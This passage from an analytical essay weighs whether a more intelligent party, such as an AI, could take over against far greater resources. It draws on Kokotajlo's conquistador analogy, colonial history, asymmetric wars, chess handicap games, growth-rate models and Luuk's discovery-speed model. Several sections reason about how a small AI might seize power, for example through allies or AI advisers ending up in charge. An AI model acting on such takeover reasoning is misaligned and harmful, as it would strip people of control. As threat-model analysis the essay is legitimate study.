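Nobody can test these possibilities with human data, because no one has come close to ten standard deviations above the mean. Studies of people three or four standard deviations above it have a milder version of the same problem, since there are few such people and even fewer in positions of power. Even among ordinary top earners, the evidence conflicts, with the relation between intelligence and income flattening in the Swedish data and getting steeper in the Finnish data.

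## Do more capable societies dominate less capable ones?

No person has ever had an enormous lead in ability over everyone else, but some societies have had large leads over others. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they had steel swords, guns and horses, while the Aztecs fought on foot with weapons of wood and stone. Such cases compare technology, organisation and experience, and are not evidence about which side had the more intelligent individuals. People who explain these leads by cumulative culture assume that there was little difference. The cases still matter for premise 2, because they show how much a side with some kind of lead can achieve against far greater numbers.

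### Three small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, brought three conquests into the debate about AI. He is not a historian and relied on Wikipedia, so his figures are approximate.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses according to Kokotajlo, or 600 men and 16 horses according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. On the way to the capital, Cortés fought some towns and allied with others that resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and gave orders through him.

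A Spanish force twice the size of Cortés's own, led by Pánfilo de Narváez, then came to arrest him for exceeding his orders. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, and the city fell that August.

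Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother and had an army of some 40,000 nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. Atahualpa agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro ambushed him. Pizarro collected a huge ransom in gold, executed him anyway, and took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533 with the help of local allies. Manco Inca, the Spaniards' puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The conquerors also fought among themselves, and Spanish rivals murdered Pizarro in 1541. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

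Afonso de Albuquerque aimed instead to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, a plan he had helped the king of Portugal make in 1506. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. In 1510 he took Goa with the help of Timoji, a Hindu privateer who had urged him to attack it, and in 1511 he took Malacca.

Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513. That year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, when his scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. By the middle of the century, merchants were again sending large amounts of pepper to Europe through the Red Sea. But Portugal kept Malacca for 130 years and Goa until 1961, which is remarkable for such a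 small country.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo thinks the three conquests show that an AI could take over the world without having more power than everyone else combined. The conquerors had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled with each other throughout. He thinks their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not by much. He concludes that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes suppose.

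To show that technology was not enough, he asks what would have happened if Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, learned from experience. The emperors had never dealt with such invaders, but the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent generations seizing ports and building forts around Africa.

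An AI might therefore not need miraculous new weapons. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge.

He is right that a small force can take over without starting out stronger than everyone else. Cortés could persuade 100,000 people to fight alongside him, so he did not need an army that size of his own. But the thought experiment about the local warriors has an explanation besides cunning. Their neighbours would have known who they were and what they wanted, and could have attacked their homes, whereas nobody in Mexico could attack Spain.

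Kokotajlo may also underestimate the Spanish technological lead in the Americas. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron or steel weapons, and their foot soldiers had no practised way of stopping a cavalry charge, so small groups of horsemen could scatter thousands. Inca forces did better after gaining some experience of horses. Albuquerque's lead was much smaller, since his enemies had gunpowder too, but he wanted only a few ports and his ships let him choose where to attack.

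### Allies, epidemics and failures

At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the attacking army. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall criticises the traditional story for leaving out the Indigenous allies and for treating the conquest as complete when it had barely begun.

Kokotajlo counts winning over the allies as part of the Spaniards' skill. But the allies had their own aims. The city-state of Tlaxcala had been fighting the Aztecs for generations and saw the Spaniards as useful recruits. In 1521 the Tlaxcalans got the Aztec defeat they wanted. The outcome that most needs explaining is the Spaniards' later control over allies who outnumbered them by about a hundred to one. Gaining that control took decades, during which settlers kept arriving from Spain and epidemics kept killing the Indigenous population.

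Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much weight as military strength and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the city only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and been driven out. He adds that it also killed Cortés's allies, that Cortés still had to fight his way in against a huge army, and that smallpox did not help Albuquerque. But he accepts that disease probably helped Cortés and Pizarro by causing chaos they could exploit, and he suggests it may have helped the Spaniards dominate their former allies.

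Suppose a small force conquers an empire that had 10,000 times its strength before an epidemic killed 90% of the empire's people. If the empire lost strength only in proportion to its dead, the force still beat an opponent a thousand times stronger. But if the dead included the ruler, his generals and the people who bring in the harvest, the survivors may have been unable to organise any defence. In Tenochtitlan, smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor after about 80 days in power.

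The conquerors failed more often than Kokotajlo allows. He denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument, because he thinks such failures were few. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks was decisive. In 1539 he took more than 600 men into what is now the south-eastern United States. He died there three years later, and only about half of his men got out. Spain never conquered the Mapuche of southern Chile, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

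The Spaniards won quickly in empires where they could seize a ruler whom millions obeyed and recruit subjects who hated him. The Maya and the Mapuche had no such ruler. Most modern states are also hard to take over this way, since kidnapping a president does not give the kidnapper command of the army. But people today are at least as divided as the peoples of Mexico were, and someone with a powerful new ally might well use it against an old enemy.

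### Hoffman and Sharman

The three conquests were part of a much longer expansion. Between 1492 and 1914, Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of the world, although Europe has only about 8% of the world's land, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, an interview with the economic historian Philip Hoffman. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he argues that the usual explanations, such as industrialisation and disease, fail. Europeans had taken at least 35% of the world by 1800, when Britain was only beginning to industrialise. Disease cannot explain the conquest of India, because Indians had the same immunity as Europeans.

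Hoffman's own explanation is that Europeans became the best in the world at using gunpowder, a Chinese invention, because their rulers fought each other constantly. He models war as a tournament in which a ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total spending. If two rulers fight over a prize worth P, and raising one unit of resources costs them c₁ and c₂, including the political cost of taxing people, then

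total spending = P / (c₁ + c₂)

If two rulers compete for a prize of 100 and each has a cost of 1 for raising money, they spend 50 in total. If both costs are halved, they spend 100. If one ruler's cost is 1 and the other's is 9, they spend only 10, and the weaker one may decide not to fight. Spending is therefore highest when the rulers are well matched, badly want to win and can tax heavily.

In Hoffman's account, this spending also let rulers try out new guns, ships and forts in each war and keep what worked. Their neighbours were close enough to copy them. China's rulers taxed less heavily and mainly fought nomads, so they had less reason to improve their guns and warships.

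In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), and at greater length in his book *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Sharman rejects this kind of explanation for the period before industrialisation. Wars within Europe had produced large state armies that fired muskets in massed volleys, but the expeditions overseas were tiny, often private, and hardly ever fought that way. Sharman thinks they succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to rulers who were too strong to fight.

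European trading rights in Asia and Africa mostly depended on the goodwill of local powers such as the Mughal Empire in India, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Empires of the Weak*. Philobiblon's *Notes from Empires of the Weak* adds that Bengal alone had more people than Britain in 1750, and that the Mughals' most dangerous enemies were Persians and Afghans. It also notes that Asia's great powers found it easy to tolerate the Europeans because they cared little about controlling the sea, which was almost all the Europeans cared about.

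Hoffman and Sharman disagree less than they appear to, because Hoffman's percentages are shares of land. Much of the land Europeans held in 1800 was in thinly populated parts of the Americas and Siberia, while most of Asia's people still lived under Asian rulers. Sharman is more convincing about the places where most people lived.

But Sharman probably underrates ships and money. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 soldiers of the East India Company, a private British firm, defeated the ruler of Bengal's army of about 50,000. Most of the company's soldiers were Indian, and it had made a secret deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back. This fits Sharman's view, but in 1765 the company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. That income and British control of the sea helped it defeat Mysore,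 one of the strongest Indian states.

Sharman treats European supremacy in the later nineteenth century as a brief exception. But that period is the most relevant to premise 2, because the technological lead was largest then. European states took nearly all of Africa within about 30 years, and most of it was independent again by the 1960s. So a very large lead brought domination, but the domination lasted only about as long as the lead in organisation and weapons remained overwhelming and Europeans were willing to pay for control.

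### Wars that the stronger side lost

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars between unequal opponents since 1800. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result because great powers usually have other commitments. A war counted as unequal if the stronger side's halved score was at least five times the weaker side's. A war would qualify, for example, if one side had a little over three times as many people and soldiers as the other.

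In his 2005 book of the same title, Arreguín-Toft found that the stronger side won 71.5% of about 200 such wars, but won less often over time.

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The Vietnam War is the best-known defeat. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its armed forces, a lead of about 50 to 1 on this measure, and much better technology. American troops usually won pitched battles, but bombing failed to break North Vietnam's will to fight, and guerrillas in the south avoided battles they would lose.

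Arreguín-Toft thinks strategy explains such results. When both sides fought directly, army against army, or both fought indirectly, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When both sides fight indirectly, guerrillas face an enemy that attacks civilians or destroys the guerrillas' hiding places. Russia, for example, eventually defeated the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in 1859 by cutting down the forests of Chechnya. When one side fought directly and the other indirectly, as in most of the Vietnam War, the weaker side won 63% of the time. These wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7, which gave the stronger side more time to tire of them.

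His figures suggest that strategy can explain only a small part of the trend. The share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9% in the first period to 22.2% in the last, about 16 percentage points. The stronger side's chance of winning was 39 points lower in such wars, so the change should have reduced its success rate by about 6 points (0.16 × 39), but the rate fell by 39 points. Nationalism, cheap modern rifles and help from rival superpowers may explain more of the decline.

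The data have other limits. Many colonial and civil wars left no record of how many soldiers took part or how they fought. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, so some wars credited to the weaker side were not outright victories. His measure of strength also leaves out technology, so the table shows how often the side with more people and soldiers won, and that side may not have been the more capable one.

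The results therefore don't fully support either side of the argument about premise 2. A great advantage in resources often fails to bring control, and in many of the wars since 1950 the losing side had better weapons too. But if the weaker side won by choosing a better strategy, its victory is an example of cleverness overcoming resources. Still, the weaker side usually won only freedom from control. North Vietnam, for example, drove the Americans out but gained no power over the United States.

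Stronger powers also often lose because they care less about winning. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that a great power fighting a small war does not have its survival at stake, so its public or its elites eventually force it to give up. The United States and its allies overthrew the Taliban government of Afghanistan within about two months in 2001, then spent twenty years trying to keep the Taliban out of power and failed. They were capable enough to topple the government but not to control the country, at least not with the losses and spending that Americans would accept. A power that did not tire of the war might have done better.

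### National test averages

The economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence test scores are only modestly related to what individuals earn but strongly related to how rich countries are. He estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for a person, while one extra point in the national average goes with roughly 6% higher output per person.

*National IQ and National Productivity* (2011) suggests four reasons why intelligence may matter more for nations than for individuals. People with higher IQ scores tend to save more, cooperate more and support policies that help markets work, and a skilled group can use production methods in which a single mistake ruins the product. Much of the benefit of a person's intelligence then goes to others. For example, Richard Trevithick, a pioneer of the high-pressure steam engine, died poor in 1833, though steam power helped make Britain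 rich.

The data behind national IQ averages are very poor. Most studies use the figures that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen published for 185 countries in 2002, or later versions of them. Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 of these countries and estimated the rest from nearby countries. Some of the results came from small or unsuitable samples. Critics traced the figure for Equatorial Guinea to children at an institution in Spain for people with developmental disabilities.

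Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas (2010) reviewed the studies of sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. They concluded that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many samples with higher scores, and they doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Europe. In 2020 the European Human Behaviour and Evolution Association advised researchers not to use the data.

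School tests are a better source. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann (2012) compared mathematics and science scores with economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Countries whose average score was higher by one standard deviation of individual pupils' scores grew about two percentage points a year faster. But many of the tests took place late in the period, so growth may have paid for better schools. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye (2017) compared scores with growth in the years that followed and found a much weaker relation.

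Even with perfect data, we should expect averages to have a stronger correlation than individual scores. Suppose that test scores and income have a correlation of 0.3 among individuals, and that luck and everything else add scatter with a standard deviation of 0.95. In groups of 10,000 people, individual luck mostly cancels out, and the scatter in the group averages is only 0.95 ÷ √10,000 = 0.0095. If the groups' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, they make average incomes vary by 0.03, and

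correlation between averages = 0.03 / √(0.03² + 0.0095²) ≈ 0.95

The correlation has risen from 0.3 to 0.95, although nobody in the example gains anything from having clever neighbours.

Averaging alone does not explain why an extra IQ point goes with 6% more income for a country but only 1% for a person. The difference could come from the benefits to others that Jones describes, but it could also arise because wealth raises test scores, or because good government raises both. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each extra year of schooling raises a person's score by one to five points. North and South Korea had one population until 1945, and the South is now more than twenty times as rich per person, so institutions can create large gaps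 in wealth without an initial difference in ability.

Jones could still be right that groups gain more from intelligence than their members do, which would matter when comparing one clever machine with many. But a rich country does not necessarily dominate others. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, and its pupils came top in mathematics, reading and science in the 2022 round of PISA, the OECD's international school tests, but it has about six million people and controls no other country.

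## When does greater skill outweigh greater resources?

Small forces have sometimes beaten large ones, but the two sides in a war differ in so many ways that nobody can say how many soldiers a given amount of skill made up for. Grace reduces the problem to two people, David, who starts with more money, allies and control, and Charlotte, who is more intelligent. Grace questions both the claim that whoever has more control today will tend to have an even larger share tomorrow, which would favour David, and the claim that the more intelligent party will overtake the one with more resources, which would favour Charlotte.

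To choose between them, we need to know how large a deficit skill can make up and how long that takes. Chess gives us a way to measure how large the deficit can be.

### Giving away a piece

Strong chess players have long offered weaker opponents a fairer game by starting without one of their own pieces. When an engine does this against a grandmaster, the score measures how much material its extra skill is worth, which an ordinary Elo rating can't measure.

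Chess engines were far stronger than any human for years before they could start without a knight and still beat a grandmaster. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster David Smerdon describes losing his first game with an extra knight against the engine Komodo, then winning the match convincingly. In March 2024 the engine Leela Chess Zero played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights and lost 7–3. Nine months later, with the same handicap, it beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, 9½–4½.

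Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the improvement to a new network the developers trained specifically for handicap games. When Leela lost to Navara, it was already much better than him at ordinary chess, but it had not yet learned to play at a disadvantage.

The table shows results with the new networks. A time limit of "3 + 2", for example, gives each player three minutes for the whole game plus two extra seconds for every move.

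| Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Awonder Liang | 3 + 2 | 8–2 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 + 2 | 8½–½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 14–2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin (rated 2473) | 60 + 30 | 3½–4½ |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714) | Mostly 3 + 2 | 44½–14½ |
| Rook | Club players and masters (average 2166) | 90 + 30 | 22–9 |
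| Queen | Players rated above 3000 in one-minute chess on the website Lichess | 1 + 0 | 363–83 |

Most of these figures come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap bots on his home computers. He gives the Benjamin, Caruana and queen results in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a forum thread with Uri Blass and others. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), he adds that other players in the top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games with an extra knight and won none. Many of the games were casual, but anyone can look them up on Lichess.

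The slow rook games came from a more careful test, held at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025. Of the 19 players, 17 had an extra rook against Leela. Wins and draws earned prize money, and the organisers took precautions against cheating. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the engine Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. A human with an extra rook could therefore play well for most of the game and still lose through a few mistakes.

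Leela makes such mistakes more likely by keeping the position complicated. It avoids even exchanges, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that creating tension matters much more in these games than playing the best moves. The side with more material should simplify.

*Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* notes that extra time helps the human much more than the engine. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in slow games. In a match at knight odds, grandmaster Awonder Liang lost heavily to Leela at 3 + 2 but scored 2½–1½ in the other four games. Kaufman had planned to start that match at 10 + 5 (*GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, 2024). He estimates that a slow game would be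 fair for a human rated about 2600 if Leela gives a knight, and about 2400 if it gives a rook.

Even in fast chess, a queen is close to the largest handicap that greater skill can overcome. In a post quoted in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025), Kaufman reports that the chess engine Leela played without a queen and beat Jaan Ehlvest, once the world number five, 3–1. Each side had three minutes, and Ehlvest thought he had lost mainly because he moved too fast. Kaufman says that the best players come out ahead against Leela without its queen if they get one extra second a move.

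In a later challenge, Leela started without its queen and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed to break even before Jeffery Xiong won 20–14, with three minutes per player plus one second per move.

### What the chessboard leaves out

Even without its queen, Leela starts with most of its material. On the traditional count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king. Leela has 92% of its opponent's material when it plays without a knight, 87% without a rook and 77% without a queen. Kaufman considers the traditional values misleading at the start of a game, but on any reasonable count these deficits are modest compared with that of a newcomer who owns a thousandth of what everyone else has.

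The lead in skill, by contrast, is very large. If Leela's ordinary strength is around 3600, like that of other top engines, starting without a knight lowers its rating by roughly 1,000 points in a slow game. A lead of 1,000 points is half the gap between a beginner and the world champion, and here it makes up for the loss of 8% of an army. The estimate is very rough, partly because Leela took only a second or two per move even in the slow games.

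Chess also protects the side with fewer resources in ways that real life doesn't. Leela gets to reply to every move, and its human opponent can't bring in more pieces, recruit allies, switch the computer off or use another engine. A grandmaster with an extra knight and a copy of Stockfish would almost certainly beat Leela.

In other respects the rules hold the more skilful side back. Both players can see every piece, so Leela can't hide its strength or lie about its plans. It can't invent a new weapon, win over the opponent's pieces as Cortés won over the Aztecs' subjects, or wait until its opponent is busy with another war. No amount of skill will win a game started without a queen if the opponent makes no serious mistakes, whereas an inventor with a large enough discovery might beat a rival who made no mistakes at all.

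### Catching up by growing faster

Unlike chess pieces, real-world resources can be invested to produce more, so a party that starts with very little can catch up if its resources grow faster than its rival's.

Suppose Charlotte has a share s of all resources and David has the rest, and her continuous growth rate is higher than his by g a year. The ratio of her resources to his starts at s/(1 − s), and after t years it is e^(gt) times as large, where e is about 2.718. They are level when the ratio reaches 1, so

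years to parity = ln((1 − s)/s) / g

| Charlotte's starting share | g = 0.02 | g = 0.1 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 years | 22 years | 2.2 years |
| 1% | 230 years | 46 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.01% | 461 years | 92 years | 9.2 years |
| One millionth | 691 years | 138 years | 13.8 years |

The starting share matters much less than the growth rate. Starting with 0.01% instead of 1% only doubles Charlotte's wait, while cutting her lead in growth to a tenth makes the wait ten times as long. A lasting lead in growth eventually outweighs any initial disadvantage. This is the best answer that defenders of premise 2 can give to Grace's question.

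But the model assumes that Charlotte's intelligence keeps making her resources grow faster than David's. His may grow faster instead, since he can use his money to hire clever advisers and buy better tools. In that case g is negative and Charlotte falls further behind. Grace similarly argues that people who use AI as a tool may be almost as capable at large, important tasks as an AI system with goals of its own.

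Large leads in growth are also hard to keep. From 1965 to 2024, shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, gained 19.9% a year on average, compared with 10.4% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. That is a g of about 0.08, enough to go from 1% to parity in 56 years. But Berkshire started tiny and after six decades was still worth less than 2% of the American stock market. Most of its lead over the index came in the early decades, and Buffett often warned that its size would hold back later returns.

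### What rivals can do about it

Rivals can copy whatever makes Charlotte grow faster. If her lead in growth rate starts at g and shrinks at a continuous rate k, the ratio of her resources to David's can never rise by more than a factor of e^(g/k). Suppose g is 1 per year and David closes half the remaining gap in growth rates every year, which makes k about 0.69. The ratio then rises by a factor of about 4.2, so she goes from 1% to about 4% and stays there. She would reach parity from 1% only if David took more than about 3.2 years to close half the gap in growth rates.

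Copying is easier when discoveries are public. Grace expects AI systems to sell most of their intellectual work, as people do, rather than build up private knowledge. Everyone would then benefit from the discoveries, and the systems would gain power mainly through wages, which might go to their owners.

Taxes on wealth slow its growth directly, but an equal tax on everyone would not change the time to parity, because it would slow both sides equally. A continuous levy of 5% a year on Charlotte alone would cut a g of 0.1 to 0.05, and she would need 92 years instead of 46. A 10% levy would stop her from ever catching up. If g were 1, the 10% levy would add only about half a year to the 4.6 years she would otherwise need.

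Governments can also take what she has. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003. The state then sent his oil company, Yukos, enormous tax bills, and most of its assets went to state-owned Rosneft. His fortune had grown extremely fast, but he depended on courts and police he did not control. If Charlotte faces a 2% risk of confiscation each year, she has about a 40% chance of keeping her fortune for 46 years but a 91% chance of keeping it for 4.6 years.

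The model treats David as one person, but he may stand for many. If they are divided, Charlotte may not need to match their combined strength, because she can deal with each separately. But they can join forces if they recognize the threat in time. Napoleon beat most of his enemies one or two at a time, but at Leipzig in 1813 he lost to Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden together.

Whether a coalition forms in time depends on how fast Charlotte is growing. Suppose her rivals take no notice until she has 10% of all resources. If g is 0.1, they then have 22 years before she reaches parity, which is plenty of time to negotiate an alliance. If g is 1, they have about two years and two months, and governments often take longer than that to agree on a trade treaty.

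### A limit on the speed of discovery

How large g could be depends partly on how much faster a cleverer party makes useful discoveries. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence has a limited effect on the speed of discovery. Someone has to test an idea before relying on it, and physical tests take time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. A new drug needs years of clinical trials, however clever its inventor.

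In Luuk's model, an agent repeatedly picks one hypothesis from a pool and tests it. A fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. The agent's intelligence, b, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random, and the random pick is productive with probability r. Its chance of a productive test is therefore b + (1 − b)r. Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it, so a cleverer agent with intelligence b₁ makes progress faster than one with b₂ by a factor of

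speed-up = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r)

Take a superintelligent agent with b₁ = 0.9, an ordinary one with b₂ = 0.1, and a pool in which one hypothesis in ten is productive. The speed-up is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.91 / 0.19 ≈ 4.8

If every hypothesis is productive, greater intelligence gives no speed-up (a factor of 1), because there are no bad choices to avoid. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speed-up rises towards b₁/b₂, which is 9 here, but never exceeds it.

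In the model, the ordinary agent needs five laboratories to match the superintelligent agent with one. With one laboratory each, the ordinary agent makes 0.19 productive tests per unit of time and the superintelligent agent makes 0.91. Five laboratories working on separate questions raise the ordinary agent's rate to 0.95. More laboratories help less when each discovery depends on the one before, because nobody can start the second test until the first is finished.

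A limited speed-up could still decide the outcome if it lasted. Suppose each party's resources grow in proportion to the research it gets out of them, and David's grow by 2% a year. If Charlotte's research is 4.8 times as productive, her resources grow by 9.6% a year, and she goes from 1% to parity in about 60 years. If it is 9 times as productive, which is the ceiling, she gets there in about 29 years. Luuk's limit is therefore evidence against a takeover within weeks, but much weaker evidence against one that takes a few decades.

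### The simulated cases

Luuk also simulated a more complicated version of the model, with 100 real hypotheses and nine worthless ones for each real one. The agents knew 10% of the real hypotheses at the start and could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital case and 100 in the physical case. In some runs, ten important hypotheses also needed authorisation, which made testing them take 20 times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical case. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that each agent took to make all the progress it could.

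| Case | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Without authorisation delays, the speed-up was close to the ceiling of 9 in both the digital and physical cases because productive hypotheses were so rare. But the superintelligent agent took about 93 times as long in the physical case as in the digital one. Luuk concludes that a high speed-up doesn't guarantee rapid progress. In an easier case, where the agents already knew 70% of the real hypotheses and there were no worthless ones, the speed-up was only 1.8.

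He thinks this leaves believers in a very fast takeover with a dilemma. Superintelligence is a great advantage only on problems where good ideas are hard to find, and in the physical world those problems usually also need slow experiments. He accepts that the dilemma is much weaker for purely digital work, such as finding flaws in software, where an agent can test ideas almost instantly.

Luuk also argues that authorisation delays slow the most intelligent agents the most, because they waste so little time otherwise. In the digital case, the delays made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary one 1.6 times as long. He recommends that governments focus on what AI systems may do and know, rather than on how intelligent they are.

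The comparison looks different if we subtract the finishing times instead of dividing them. The superintelligent agent finished the digital task 79.8 units of time before the ordinary one without delays, and 94.5 units before it with delays. In the physical task, delays increased its lead from 7,774 units to 8,247. If the first to finish gets a decisive weapon, the important quantity is how long it alone has the weapon, and the delays did not shorten that time. They did postpone when anyone got it, which gives other people more time to prepare.

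### Can intelligence make tests cheaper?

The ceiling of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose for the two agents and from his assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of what to test. Nobody has measured b for human scientists. If the ordinary agent's b is 0.009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling is 100, and the simulated speed-up in the physical case is about 55.

The assumption that each test takes a fixed time matters even more. If the cleverer agent can also run each test in a tenth of the time, the speed-up in the worked example rises from 4.8 to 48. Luuk acknowledges in an appendix that this assumption is the model's strongest. He replies that a new method of testing is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to develop and check at the usual slow pace.

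Developing a better method takes time, but it only has to be done once, and it speeds up every later test. Suppose a project needs 100 tests in sequence, each taking a month. A scientist who first spends ten months making the tests ten times faster would finish in 20 months instead of 100. Luuk grants that better instruments could speed up later tests in this way, and that his simulation doesn't account for it.

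A clever experimenter can also learn more from each test. Suppose one of 1,024 blood samples is infected. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. But if the experimenter mixes a little blood from half the samples and tests the mixture, the result rules out half of the 1,024. Repeating this with the remaining samples finds the infected one in ten tests.

Luuk thinks that more informative experiments would reduce the number needed only by a constant factor, which he considers small compared with the speed-up already in the model. In this example, however, the saving is about fiftyfold, and it grows with the number of samples. Real problems can rarely be divided so neatly, but the saving here comes entirely from a better choice of test and requires no new equipment.

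Sometimes prediction can replace a test. Finding a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years, while DeepMind's program AlphaFold often predicts it accurately within minutes or hours. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as laboratories had worked out. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had found in half a century of experiments. Where nobody has collected such data, even a cleverer machine would have to begin with experiments.

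Some delays would remain even then. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug causes cancer after ten years may find an early warning sign in the blood, but only a long study can show that the sign is reliable. Parties with more money can run many such studies at once, and those with authority can decide who may run them.

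## What advantages and handicaps would machines have that clever people do not?

An AI model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their computer chips allow. Nobody could copy John von Neumann, who could be in only one place at a time and died in 1957. The people in the studies of intelligence and power each had one body and 24 hours in a day, so we can't tell from the results what a mind without those limits could do.

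### Copying, speed and coordination

Every physicist needs about 25 years of upbringing and education. Training an AI model can be very expensive, but it only has to be done once, and each extra copy needs only the computing power to run it. A developer can also use copies of its best model for every job, whereas a law firm can't assign its best lawyer to every case.

Machines may also think faster. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that advanced AI will take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 50 times human speed, a 40-hour work week takes 48 minutes. Extra workers can't always replace extra speed. Fifty lawyers can review fifty contracts in the time one lawyer takes to review one, but they can't do much to speed up an argument in which every step depends on the one before. AI 2027's *Compute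 Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the near future of AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power.

If one salesperson learns how to handle a difficult customer, colleagues have to learn it for themselves. A developer could use what one copy of an AI learns to improve every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) gives reasons to expect less from this advantage. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation. Companies may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI developers.

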